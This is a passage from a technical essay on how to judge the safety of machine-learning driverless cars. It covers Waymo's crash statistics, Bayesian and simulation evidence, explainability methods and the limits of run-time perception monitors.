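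The miles must also be independent, meaning that an accident in one does not make an accident in another more likely. Cars that run copies of the same network break this assumption because they share its defects. If the network cannot recognise a person in a soaked coat, that defect can cause accidents across the whole fleet in the first wet week. A driving record from before that week is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent miles would be.

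### The comparison of injuries

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a maker can compare its injury rate with that of human drivers much sooner. Waymo does this for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes its own crash data from the reports NHTSA requires, and includes every crash in which something touched one of its moving driverless cars, whoever was at fault.

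Waymo's researchers calculate the crash rate for human drivers from police records and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties. They leave out freeways and include only passenger vehicles. Because busy districts have more crashes per mile, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that are never reported to the police.

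| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The intervals follow from the counts if the human benchmark is treated as exactly known, so they account for chance variation in the counts but not for error in the benchmark. The adjustment for unreported injuries is an obvious possible source of error, because reporting may differ between cities. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The reduction in airbag crashes involves no such adjustment and is also 82%.

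The severity of crashes also matters. A car that rarely crashes but doesn't brake before it hits something could cause few injuries and many deaths. Waymo's serious crashes have fallen further than its injury crashes as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect from such a car.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, with data from 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, the cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections than the human benchmark. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. The results are similar or slightly better with almost five times the mileage.

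### An outside check and the critics

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers started with the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and incidents with the automation switched off. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A deployed airbag was enough for a crash to count, but a complaint of pain from someone who walked away was not.

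Only 22% of the crashes passed this filter, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver. These cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is a 68% reduction, with a range of about 60% to 76% when only chance is taken into account. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. If anything, the filter understates the reduction, because many human drivers don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

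The two analyses differ widely on San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes there than human drivers, the weakest result for any city except Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher but the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest improvement in any city. The studies count different kinds of crash over different years, and Waymo's weighting for busy districts probably has a large effect in San Francisco. An authority would have to resolve this difference before relying on one city's result.

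IIHS also considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but without their mileage it could not tell whether either number was high or low. So even if a long record were enough for approval, Waymo is the only American company that has published one outsiders can check.

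Critics of Waymo's figures object to the human drivers used for comparison. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. The article also reports that Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, thinks dashboards like Waymo's can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

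The age of human drivers' cars probably explains little of the difference between their injury claim rate and Waymo's. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

The point about distracted drivers is harder to answer, and it matters because the UN rules and the British draft principles both use a careful driver as their standard. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. Kalra and Paddock's figures allow a rough check. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If the same shares applied to serious crashes in these cities, and careful drivers avoided all the crashes involving these factors,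 the benchmark would fall from 58 serious crashes to 27. Waymo's three would still be 89% fewer. The shares are old and national, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

A more serious limit is that the record covers only some driving conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. None of the five cities gets much snow. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Within these limits, the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

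### Deaths in 271 million miles

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance that Waymo's cars have driven. If Waymo's cars had had none, the upper confidence limit on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, and less than another week of driving without a death would bring it down to the human rate.

But at least one person has died. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. Few people would blame the Waymo car, but the comparison with human drivers ignores fault, so the death counts. Waymo's three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so it has had between one and three fatal crashes, unless some fell outside the comparison, for example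 on a freeway.

With one death, the estimated rate is 0.37 deaths per 100 million miles, and the upper limit is 1.75. With three deaths, the estimate is 1.11 and the upper limit is 2.86. Both upper limits are above the human rate. A fleet with the same death rate as the average American driver would have one death or none over this distance about one time in five.

The national death rate is a crude benchmark. It covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in its cities, and it does not report deaths separately.

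Waymo's fleet could fairly soon have driven enough miles to show a death rate below the national one. It had driven 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026) and added about 50 million in the next three months, or roughly 4 million a week. At that pace it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, which would be enough if there had been no more than two deaths by then. If there have already been three, it needs at least 710 million. Reaching the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing a 20% improvement would take another 53 years.

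### Counting what the assessor already knows

The 3/n rule does not use anything known about the car before it started driving, but Bayesian statistics can. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a degree of belief about the failure rate, and updates it as the car drives more miles. However, a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no assessor has beliefs that detailed.

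Strigini, Littlewood and colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". The method finds the least favourable prior that fits the statement. This prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from a safe one.

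Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence, ε a tenth of the human rate and p the human rate itself. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car's rate is no higher than p is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

If the assessor starts out 90% sure (θ = 90%), this reaches 95% after 76 million miles, well short of the 275 million that the simple rule requires. It takes 300 million miles if the assessor starts out 50% sure, and 524 million at 10%. The prior therefore reduces the driving needed only if the assessor already has good reason to trust the car.

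Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed taking the prior from a strong safety case. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, monitoring could then update either the main claim, using crashes alone, or individual claims beneath it, such as the rate at which the camera misses people. The updates would have to account for correlation between the things the maker monitors.

The 90% therefore has to come from evidence of how the maker specified, trained and tested the car, and there is no accepted standard for that evidence. BAE Systems and its adviser would probably have given a high θ for the Nimrod. If the initial confidence has no basis, the 76 million miles are much weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

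A fatal crash also reduces the guaranteed confidence to nothing. The assessor's claim that the rate is "at most" a tenth of the human one allows a rate of zero, and the least favourable prior now puts the whole 90% there. A car with a rate of zero cannot have a fatal crash, so the crash rules out that possibility. To continue, the assessor has to add and justify a minimum rate that even a very good car could not beat.

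### Simulated miles

An assessor learns very little from most road miles, because nothing happens during them. A simulator can skip those miles. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the Hamburg car once every 10,000 miles, and the team simulates a million such encounters. The car would have to drive 10 billion miles to meet that many on the road.

To turn the results into a death rate, the team multiplies the frequency of each type of situation by the chance that the car kills someone in it, then adds up the products. The rate is accurate only if the inputs are. If pedestrians actually step out every 2,000 miles, the team's estimate for that situation is five times too low. The list of situations must also be complete, and the simulated sensors must fail where the real ones do. If a simulator draws a soaked coat as brightly as a dry one, it will produce a million successful stops and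 miss a fault that kills people in wet weather. In SMIRK's simulator, every pedestrian gave the same radar signal.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the car would prevent many of the deaths that people cause now. The study can't reveal crashes that only a computer would cause, because every case came from human driving.

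Until recently, assessors had no international method for judging whether a simulator is good enough. ISO has now published one, ISO/PAS 34506 (Highways News, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, November 2026). Manufacturers can use it to support their evidence under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

The standard qualifies a simulator on its performance, its development process and its use. A team can measure performance by running the same scenario in the simulator and on a track, but only if the scenario is safe to stage. For other scenarios the team has to extrapolate, and an assessor will want to know how it built and checked the model. Anyone who uses simulation to avoid judging the car's development process therefore still has to judge how the simulator was developed.

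Like ISO/PAS 8800, the document is not yet a full international standard. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British automated-driving developer that contributed to the document, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

### Adding miles in stages

Companies can also gather miles by releasing the car gradually. Participants at Dagstuhl had seen companies do this and called it bootstrapping. As Troubitsyna and colleagues describe it, a company drives X miles with a safety driver and no crash, takes that as evidence of a certain level of safety, and then drives Y miles without the safety driver. If those miles also go well, the company extends the claim and drives further.

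By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company that has driven 10 million miles without a death has, on that record alone, only an even chance of driving another 10 million without one. If it succeeds, it has the same chance of driving a further 20 million without a death. After the first 10 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, so the record cannot rule out a rate that would mean three deaths in the next 10 million. Any belief that the next 10 million will be safer than that must rest on other evidence, such as test results, simulation or a good record on injuries.

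Removing the safety driver also changes the system the company is measuring. Suppose the driver took over 50 times during the first stage. Some of those interventions may have prevented a death, and others were probably unnecessary. To tell which, the company has to simulate what the car would have done alone, so its record is partly based on simulation. Traffic and weather may also have been different, and cautious safety drivers intervene earlier than relaxed ones.

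The calculation also depends on which crashes are counted. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that a manufacturer may argue that a crash doesn't count because it was extremely rare, because someone else was at fault, or because the next version of the software has fixed the cause. Any of these may be true, but a manufacturer that removes crashes for such reasons and keeps the miles can make an unsafe fleet look safe. Waymo avoids this in its comparison by counting crashes regardless of fault.

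The participants disagreed about whether the practice is acceptable. Some argued that a company can't sell a driverless car without showing that it works without a driver. Others thought the real purpose was marketing, and that a safety driver should stay in the car while the company is still building confidence in it. They also discussed how to explain the risk to senior managers and the public.

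Starting with a few cars on quiet streets limits the harm a serious defect can cause, but it does not make the early driving record stronger evidence of safety.

### What the record can support, and when

Cars build up a road record only after someone has allowed them on the road, so Waymo's 271 million miles could not have justified its first driverless trip. Waymo doesn't claim that they did. It describes the comparison as a retrospective check and uses its safety case to decide whether a software release is safe enough. An authority that must approve a vehicle type before sale, as in Europe, needs evidence that is available before those miles are driven.

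The record is more useful to authorities that decide later. If Waymo applied to operate in Hamburg, the German authority could look at its pedestrian crashes in five American cities, evidence that no maker could have offered ten years ago. The authority would have to judge how much of the record applies to a city with dark, wet winters and different traffic rules. The American data would not settle that, but it would leave less uncertainty than there is with an untested car.

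Each software update raises a similar question. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too few in each group for useful statistics. It also points out that researchers combine data from several manufacturers when they study emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to measure how the fleet has affected road safety so far, but an assessor approving the next version needs evidence about that version.

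Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every month. Each version then drives about 17 million miles. A month without a death would put an upper limit on the death rate of 17 per 100 million miles, which is sixteen times the human rate. Injury crashes provide much better evidence because they are more common. At Waymo's present rate, the fleet would have about 12 in the month. If an update doubled the rate, there would be 23, and the maker would probably notice.

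A narrower fault is harder to detect. Suppose the team retrains its detector to recognise hooded coats, and the new version misses cyclists so often that injury crashes with them rise to the rate for human drivers. The fleet would have about four of these crashes in the month instead of the usual one every seven or eight weeks. Someone would notice the pattern only after several cyclists had been hurt.

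The maker can apply the old version's driving record to the new one if it can show that the update changed little that affects safety. After retraining, showing this requires repeated tests, comparisons in simulation and records of what changed in the data. An assessor who accepts a driving record in place of a development lifecycle will therefore still need much of the lifecycle's evidence at the next update.

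## Whether explainability and monitoring are evidence of safety

A driving record comes too late for the first approval and may not carry over to the next software version. Some engineers therefore look for evidence in the learned component itself, which a maker can test before any car goes on the road. An assessor might approve a car without a long road record or an agreed lifecycle if camera noise barely affects its pedestrian detector, the detector's confidence scores are reliable, engineers can find out why it gave a particular output, and a separate monitor catches most of its mistakes. The strength of this evidence depends on whether such properties make accidents less likely, and by how much.

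### DEEL's eight properties

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by Delseny and colleagues, lists eight properties that a system based on machine learning should have before certification. The paper came from a French working group in DEEL, a French and Canadian research project on dependable and explainable learning.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Auditability | How far someone independent can examine the development and verification process |
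| Data quality | How free the data are of defects, and how far they have the desired features |
| Explainability | How far people can understand the model's behaviour |
| Maintainability | Whether engineers can extend or improve the system while it still meets its unchanged requirements |
| Resilience | Whether the system continues to operate after an error or a fault |
| Robustness | Whether the system does its job on abnormal or unknown inputs (global), and responds alike to similar inputs (local) |
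| Specifiability | How correctly and completely a list of requirements can describe the system |
| Verifiability | Whether testers can determine that an implementation meets its requirements |

Monitorability, the degree to which a system's unsafe or unreliable states can be detected while it runs, is not on the list. The group instead discusses run-time monitoring under resilience, along with the problems of defining abnormal behaviour and deciding how to respond to it. This placement is sensible because monitorability depends on the rest of the car as well as on the network. For example, the same detector is easier to monitor if the car also has a lidar.

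The group considered the eight properties necessary as a set, but not sufficient. Several concern something other than the trained network, such as the maker's records (auditability), the images (data quality) or the whole system (resilience). It is also hard to prove that any set of properties covers everything certification is meant to ensure. The European aviation regulator, EASA, instead started from existing software and hardware standards. It proposed an "abstraction layer" that would extract the properties those standards were written to secure, whatever technology the maker uses. Delseny and colleagues expected that this layer, too, would need additions for machine learning.

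To use a property in a safety argument, a team has to connect it to a hazard. For the driverless car in Hamburg, the chain might run as follows:

1. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for someone in a soaked, dark coat.
2. The relevant property is robustness to low contrast between a person and the road.
3. The target is that halving the contrast raises the share of missed pedestrians by no more than one in 10,000.
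4. The evidence is a test on images that the developers have never used, at full and at half contrast.

An assessor can question each link. Testing at half contrast may be too mild to represent a wet November evening, or the team may have set the target without working out how many collisions it allows. But if the links hold, a better test result means that fewer people will be hit.

Delseny and colleagues apply the same reasoning to explainability. They write that the model could remain a black box if the safety assessment leads to no requirement for explainability or robustness. A maker has to demonstrate a property in depth only when the safety argument relies on it.

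### Robustness and calibrated uncertainty

Local robustness has an exact definition. A network is δ-locally robust if it gives the same label to any two images x and x′ whose distance ‖x − x′‖ is at most δ. Proving this for a small δ can show that ordinary camera noise will not make the detector lose a pedestrian it has found, but it cannot show that the detector will recognise someone in an unfamiliar coat.

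Robustness also concerns only whether the answer stays the same, so a detector that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust, even though it is wrong whenever one is present. Networks do poorly even in this limited sense when someone alters images to fool them. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best accuracy on RobustBench, an established test of this kind, was not much above 70%.

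A detector is well calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to its answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, about 1% of the objects to which it gives a 1% chance of being a pedestrian should be pedestrians. According to the Academies' Finding 3-5, learned components need to provide calibrated uncertainty that the rest of the system can use to make decisions. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again from closer, or turn up its headlights. Without calibrated probabilities, it has no sound basis for deciding when to do so.

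However, calibration only shows that scores are right on average. Suppose the detector gives 10,000 objects a 1% chance of being a pedestrian, and 100 of them are. The scores are perfectly calibrated overall. But if all 100 pedestrians are among the 500 objects detected on wet evenings, the true chance on those evenings is 20%, and a car that brakes only above 5% will hit people whom the detector scored at 1%. The team can check calibration separately for wet evenings, but only if it thinks to do so and has the images. The Academies add that calibration always assumes a particular mix of conditions after deployment, and that the calibration data should match that mix as closely as possible.

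### How an attribution map is made

The usual way to explain a network's output for an image is an attribution map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Suppose the Hamburg detector gives an image a pedestrian score s of 0.95. Training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. The same method can calculate the derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ, which measures how a small change in the brightness xᵢ of each pixel would affect the score. The map shows pixels with large derivatives as bright spots.

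A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. If the score is already close to its maximum, slightly brightening or darkening the pedestrian's coat may barely change it, so the map may be dark where the person is standing. Another method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time with grey and records how far the score drops. This takes longer because the network must process a new image for every patch, but the result is easier to interpret.

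Suppose the team covers the pedestrian and the score falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. The team then covers the zebra crossing under her feet, and the score falls to 0.30. Most pedestrians in the training images were probably on crossings, and the network has learned to rely on the stripes. The detector may still do well on the held-back test images, because most pedestrians there are on crossings too. On the road, it would miss someone who steps out between parked cars.

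The classifier mentioned earlier that used snow to tell bears from dogs had this kind of fault. In Finding 3-6, the National Academies call for tests to check that learned components have not picked up such accidental correlations, and for better test data and explanation methods to make those tests possible. The Academies also describe mutation tests, in which testers change the background or other irrelevant parts of an image and see whether the answer changes.

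The map suggests that the Hamburg team's detector relies on crossings, but it does not show how many people the car will miss as a result. To find out, the team could paste 1,000 pedestrians onto images of plain asphalt. If the detector finds 990 of them on crossings but only 800 on asphalt, the team has a figure that an assessor can use and a reason to collect more images and retrain. The team could have run the same test without the map if somebody had thought of crossings.

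A 2016 experiment supports this use of explanations. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. They showed its answers to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and ten trusted it. After the students also saw which parts of each image the classifier relied on, only three did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible influence rose from 12 to 25. But the fault was very obvious, and the students saw only a handful of pictures, which were chosen to reveal it.

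### Maps that survived the loss of the model

An attribution map can look convincing without depending much on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made new maps as they went. A network with random parameters can no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should change.

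When the network's later layers were made random, maps made from simple derivatives changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses one of those layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. An outline of a pedestrian looks like a good reason to report a pedestrian, so a reviewer could easily have accepted such a map as evidence.

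In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels. These networks could memorise the training images, but there was no real relationship between image and label to learn. Some methods still produced maps much like those for a network trained on the correct labels.

Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the network, not that it identifies the true reason for an output. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) also found that parts of a network that respond strongly tend to keep a strong influence on the output even after the layers above them become random. Even a faithful map should therefore change only partly, so a method that does badly on these tests is not necessarily worse than one that does well.

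Two later studies by Adebayo and other colleagues tested whether people can find faulty models with these maps, which an assessor would care about more. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), several methods revealed a known reliance on the background but were much less useful for finding mislabelled training images. People asked to judge whether a model was fit for use failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on whether the model's answers were right.

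The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), made the task more realistic by not telling the user which accidental signal to look for. The methods did badly, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some maps also pointed to an accidental signal that the model did not use.

In practice, reviewers usually have no particular fault in mind, and they may look through hundreds of maps and see nothing wrong. A reviewer who does suspect that the Hamburg detector relies on zebra crossings can check with a map, but also with a mutation test, which gives a number. Maps that show no such fault are therefore weak evidence that the detector has none, but a map that reveals one is useful because the team can confirm it by experiment.

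### What SAFEXPLAIN built

The European Union funded SAFEXPLAIN, a project that ended in September 2025, to bring explainable learned components into cars, trains and satellites. Its premise was close to the view that certification is blocked. According to CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the project's report to the EU on its first 18 months, functional safety standards are incompatible with the way engineers develop machine-learning software.

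The Swedish research institute RISE, one of the partners, describes work to design explainable deep-learning components and safety patterns in *Safe and explainable critical embedded systems based on AI*. Safety patterns are reusable arrangements of components for different levels of reliance on the network. According to CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, the explainable components were meant to include new ways to explain whether a prediction can be trusted. This aim differs from showing which pixels mattered, because a component that signals which predictions not to trust while the car is driving acts as a monitor.

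The finished demonstrators also combine explanation with monitoring. The main one is a small modular system that shows how engineers can place a learned component inside a safety pattern, with run-time monitoring and "explainability-by-design" (insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025)). The space company AIKO applied the approach to a spacecraft that uses a network to estimate the position and orientation of a satellite it is approaching from grey-scale camera images. The system also includes redundancy, diagnostics and supervision, which would offer much the same protection even if nobody could explain the network's estimates.

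Another partner, exida Development, published *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which lists driving situations and the conditions in them that can trigger unsafe behaviour. The list is useful to testers whether or not the component is explainable. SAFEXPLAIN made a reasonable case for building explanation into a wider safety architecture, but researchers building a demonstrator do not have to persuade an authority that the explanations themselves reduce risk.

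### How much explanation is enough

The specialists who met at Dagstuhl in April 2024 considered explainability critical for establishing trust in a complex system and essential for developing it efficiently, but they found no consensus on minimum requirements. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the requirements depend on the audience, the purpose and the time available. An engineer looking for a shortcut in the training data can spend a week on maps and tests. An accident investigator needs recorded data from the moments before a crash, while a passenger may only want to know why the car has stopped.

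Participants also wondered whether something less than a full explanation would be enough, such as being able to reproduce the behaviour or find a root cause. This would fit the UN drafting group's proposal that makers analyse the root cause of collisions during road tests. For that analysis, the Hamburg team needs to show that a shortage of hooded coats in the training data caused a miss, perhaps by retraining with and without such coats, because an attribution map of the fatal image would not establish the cause.

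Explainability can also reduce performance. Systems with separate modules or layers are easier to explain than a single large end-to-end network, because engineers can see whether an error arose in detection, prediction or braking. But the participants had no agreed way to weigh this against the advantages of an end-to-end system. If an end-to-end car hits fewer people than a modular one, a minimum requirement for explainability could keep it off the road.

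In June 2026 the British government proposed to leave explainability out of its safety principles for driverless vehicles. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), puts explainability and cyber resilience among matters that are "best dealt with elsewhere". An earlier call for evidence had asked about leaving out explainability, cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring. Of the 61 respondents who answered, 61% agreed and 26% disagreed, according to the Department for Transport's 2026 summary of responses. Some of those who disagreed objected only to the treatment of cyber resilience.

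Those who wanted a principle on explainability mostly argued that the public must understand why a vehicle behaved as it did to trust it. They also thought that omitting the principle could weaken ethical oversight and make fairness harder to ensure. These are good reasons to require explanations somewhere in the law, particularly after a crash, but they concern trust and accountability more than the chance that a vehicle will hit someone. The British draft assesses how the vehicle drives, so leaving out explainability is at least consistent with that approach.

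The decision is not final, and Parliament has to approve the final text. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology industry's association, techUK, supports keeping the statement narrow. techUK also asks the department to publish a guide showing where the wider rules address each public concern, so that people do not mistake a concern's exclusion from the statement for a lack of protection.

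### A complex component, a simpler monitor and a fallback

Monitoring starts from the assumption that the network will sometimes be wrong. Usually, a complex component performs the task, a simpler monitor checks it, and a fallback puts the vehicle into a safe state when the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor and fallback can prevent harm by themselves, the team can develop them to a high integrity level under existing standards and use a network that would never reach that level.

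Monitoring works well for path planning. Suppose a network proposes a path through traffic, and a page of code checks that the path keeps a minimum distance from every object the sensors have reported. If the path comes too close to an object, the car brakes. A reviewer can read that page of code, and a tester can measure how much of it the tests cover.

Monitoring perception is much harder. A monitor that could tell directly that the detector had missed a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector, with the same difficulties. Engineers therefore look for indirect signs of error, such as a person disappearing suddenly after being tracked through twenty camera images, or the lidar registering a solid object where the camera reports empty road. The specialists at Dagstuhl considered checks like these promising, along with comparing the detector's output with a detailed map of the area.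 But they doubted that anyone could write rule-based monitors for every learned component. A learned monitor would be possible, but Troubitsyna and colleagues note that it would make the safety argument even harder.

Someone must also decide what happens when the monitor and the network disagree. Suppose a lidar-based monitor detects a cloud of steam over a manhole as an obstacle, while the camera network correctly reports no pedestrian. A car that always follows the monitor will stop unnecessarily, but if the network can override the monitor, it can also do so when the obstacle is a person. The Dagstuhl participants called this problem arbitration and left it open. They also warned that a monitor may constrain the system too tightly. They thought guarding learned components with conventional ones was a way to gain confidence, particularly in aviation, but that it gave up much of the benefit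 of the network's ability to handle cases that no rule covers.

The fallback has to work in the time available. Under the European braking rule, the Hamburg software may have only about 0.8 seconds between a person first coming into view and the start of braking. At ten images a second, the monitor has to identify the detector's failure and the fallback has to begin within about eight images.

### When the monitor has the same blind spots

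Suppose the Hamburg detector misses the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 encounters, and a monitor catches 90% of those misses in time to stop. That leaves one uncaught miss in every 10,000 encounters. The assessor can credit the monitor with this tenfold reduction without understanding the network.

Now suppose that the monitor cannot detect a fifth of the misses at all, because the conditions that defeat the detector also defeat the monitor. It still catches 90% of the others. If m is the detector's miss rate, b the share of misses to which the monitor is blind and c the share of the remaining misses that it catches, the rate that remains is

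m × (b + (1 − b)(1 − c)).

With m = 0.001, b = 0.2 and c = 0.9, this is 2.8 in 10,000, almost three times the earlier figure. Even if the monitor caught every miss outside its blind spot, two in 10,000 would remain. To get back to one in 10,000, the team has to reduce the blind spot to a tenth of the misses or less, for instance with a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

The team also has to measure the monitor's 90% catch rate. If it tests 100,000 encounters, it can expect about 100 misses on which to try the monitor. If the monitor catches 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is roughly 82% to 95%, so the car may miss anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 pedestrians in 10,000. Deliberately difficult images would produce more misses with less effort, but the team would then have to show that they resemble the misses that would happen on the road. The Dagstuhl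 participants gave a related warning against claiming diversity between components without proof that they are dissimilar enough.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many perception monitors are designed to detect inputs unlike those in the training data. A typical one measures how far the network's internal representation of an image or object, a long list of numbers, is from the representations of familiar examples, and raises an alarm if the distance is above a threshold. The National Academies think every learned component should have a detector of this kind.

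They also explain why the monitor will never be perfect. A network learns to represent only what it needs for its training task. If every pedestrian in the training data was upright, the network may not have learned to represent posture. Its representation of someone who has fallen over in the road would then not capture that difference from the training examples, so the distance may stay small and the monitor may give no warning. More varied training data helps, but nobody can guarantee that it includes every kind of variation that matters.

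Testing has a similar limit. A team needs unfamiliar inputs to test a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but once it has collected them, it will usually want to train on them, which makes them familiar. It can hold some back for testing, but the results apply to the road only if those inputs resemble the surprises the car will meet later. According to the Academies' Finding 3-7, nobody can check that assumption before deployment. Detecting whether the car has left its ODD poses the same problem, although independent teams can reduce the risk by collecting their own examples of conditions outside the ODD.

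Published results suggest that these monitors are useful but far from reliable. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) used an object detector trained on American street scenes and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar objects passed as familiar. With the simplest method, which uses only the network's own confidence, about 81% of the unfamiliar objects in one test set also passed. Their own method reduced this to about 44%, and on a second test set about 36% passed.

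Some of these errors may come from the tests. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, found that around 13% of the objects the detector reported in standard test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images were in fact of familiar types. They also retrained a street-scene detector on artificial unfamiliar objects chosen to look like familiar ones. Together with a filter, this made the detector report 88% fewer unfamiliar objects as familiar.

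That is a large improvement, but it doesn't help if the detector misses the woman in the dark coat entirely, because these tests score only objects that the detector has found and may have mislabelled. A monitor that assesses the whole image could still raise an alarm, though one person at dusk may change the image very little.

An input's unfamiliarity is also a poor indicator of whether the network will make a mistake. A detector may recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume but miss an ordinary pedestrian in an ordinary street. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) showed that a monitor can be very good at recognising unfamiliar images and still give a false impression of safety, because it is not the best monitor for catching the network's mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and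 colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that common methods measure whether an input has unusual features or whether the network is unsure of the label, and neither is the same as whether the input comes from outside the training data.

For a safety case, the team should measure how many of the detector's dangerous misses the monitor catches, because a score for recognising unfamiliar images is not a value for c.

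### False alarms at speed

A monitor that raises an alarm all the time catches every miss, so a catch rate is meaningful only together with a false-alarm rate. The threshold in the street-scene tests rejected 5% of familiar objects. If a busy street contains 20 familiar objects and the camera takes ten images a second, the monitor would raise ten false alarms a second on average. To raise only one an hour, it could reject only about one familiar object in 720,000. A threshold that rejects so few familiar objects would also let through many more unfamiliar ones than the published figures indicate.

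The team can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, five consecutive ones for the same object would be very rare. But a parked trailer that sets off one false alarm looks much the same in the next image, so it will probably set off another. Waiting for five images also takes half a second of the 0.8 seconds the car has, and at 60 km/h it travels more than 8 metres in that time.

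The safety cage in SMIRK, the Swedish braking system, also raised false alarms when it mistook real pedestrians for unfamiliar objects. In those cases the system did not brake, which could be fatal in a driverless car.

In the Hamburg example, suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1% of the encounters that the detector handles correctly. In 100,000 encounters, it catches 90 of the 100 misses and stops the car needlessly 999 times, or about 11 times for every pedestrian it protects. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on speed. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. With a reaction time of one second, that is about 8 metres at 30 km/h, 17 metres at 60 km/h and 36 metres at 130 km/h. Most needless stops in a quiet residential street will only annoy people,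 but on a motorway, where there are hardly any pedestrians to protect, a needless stop can cause a pile-up. A robot arm in a factory can usually stop with much less risk to others.

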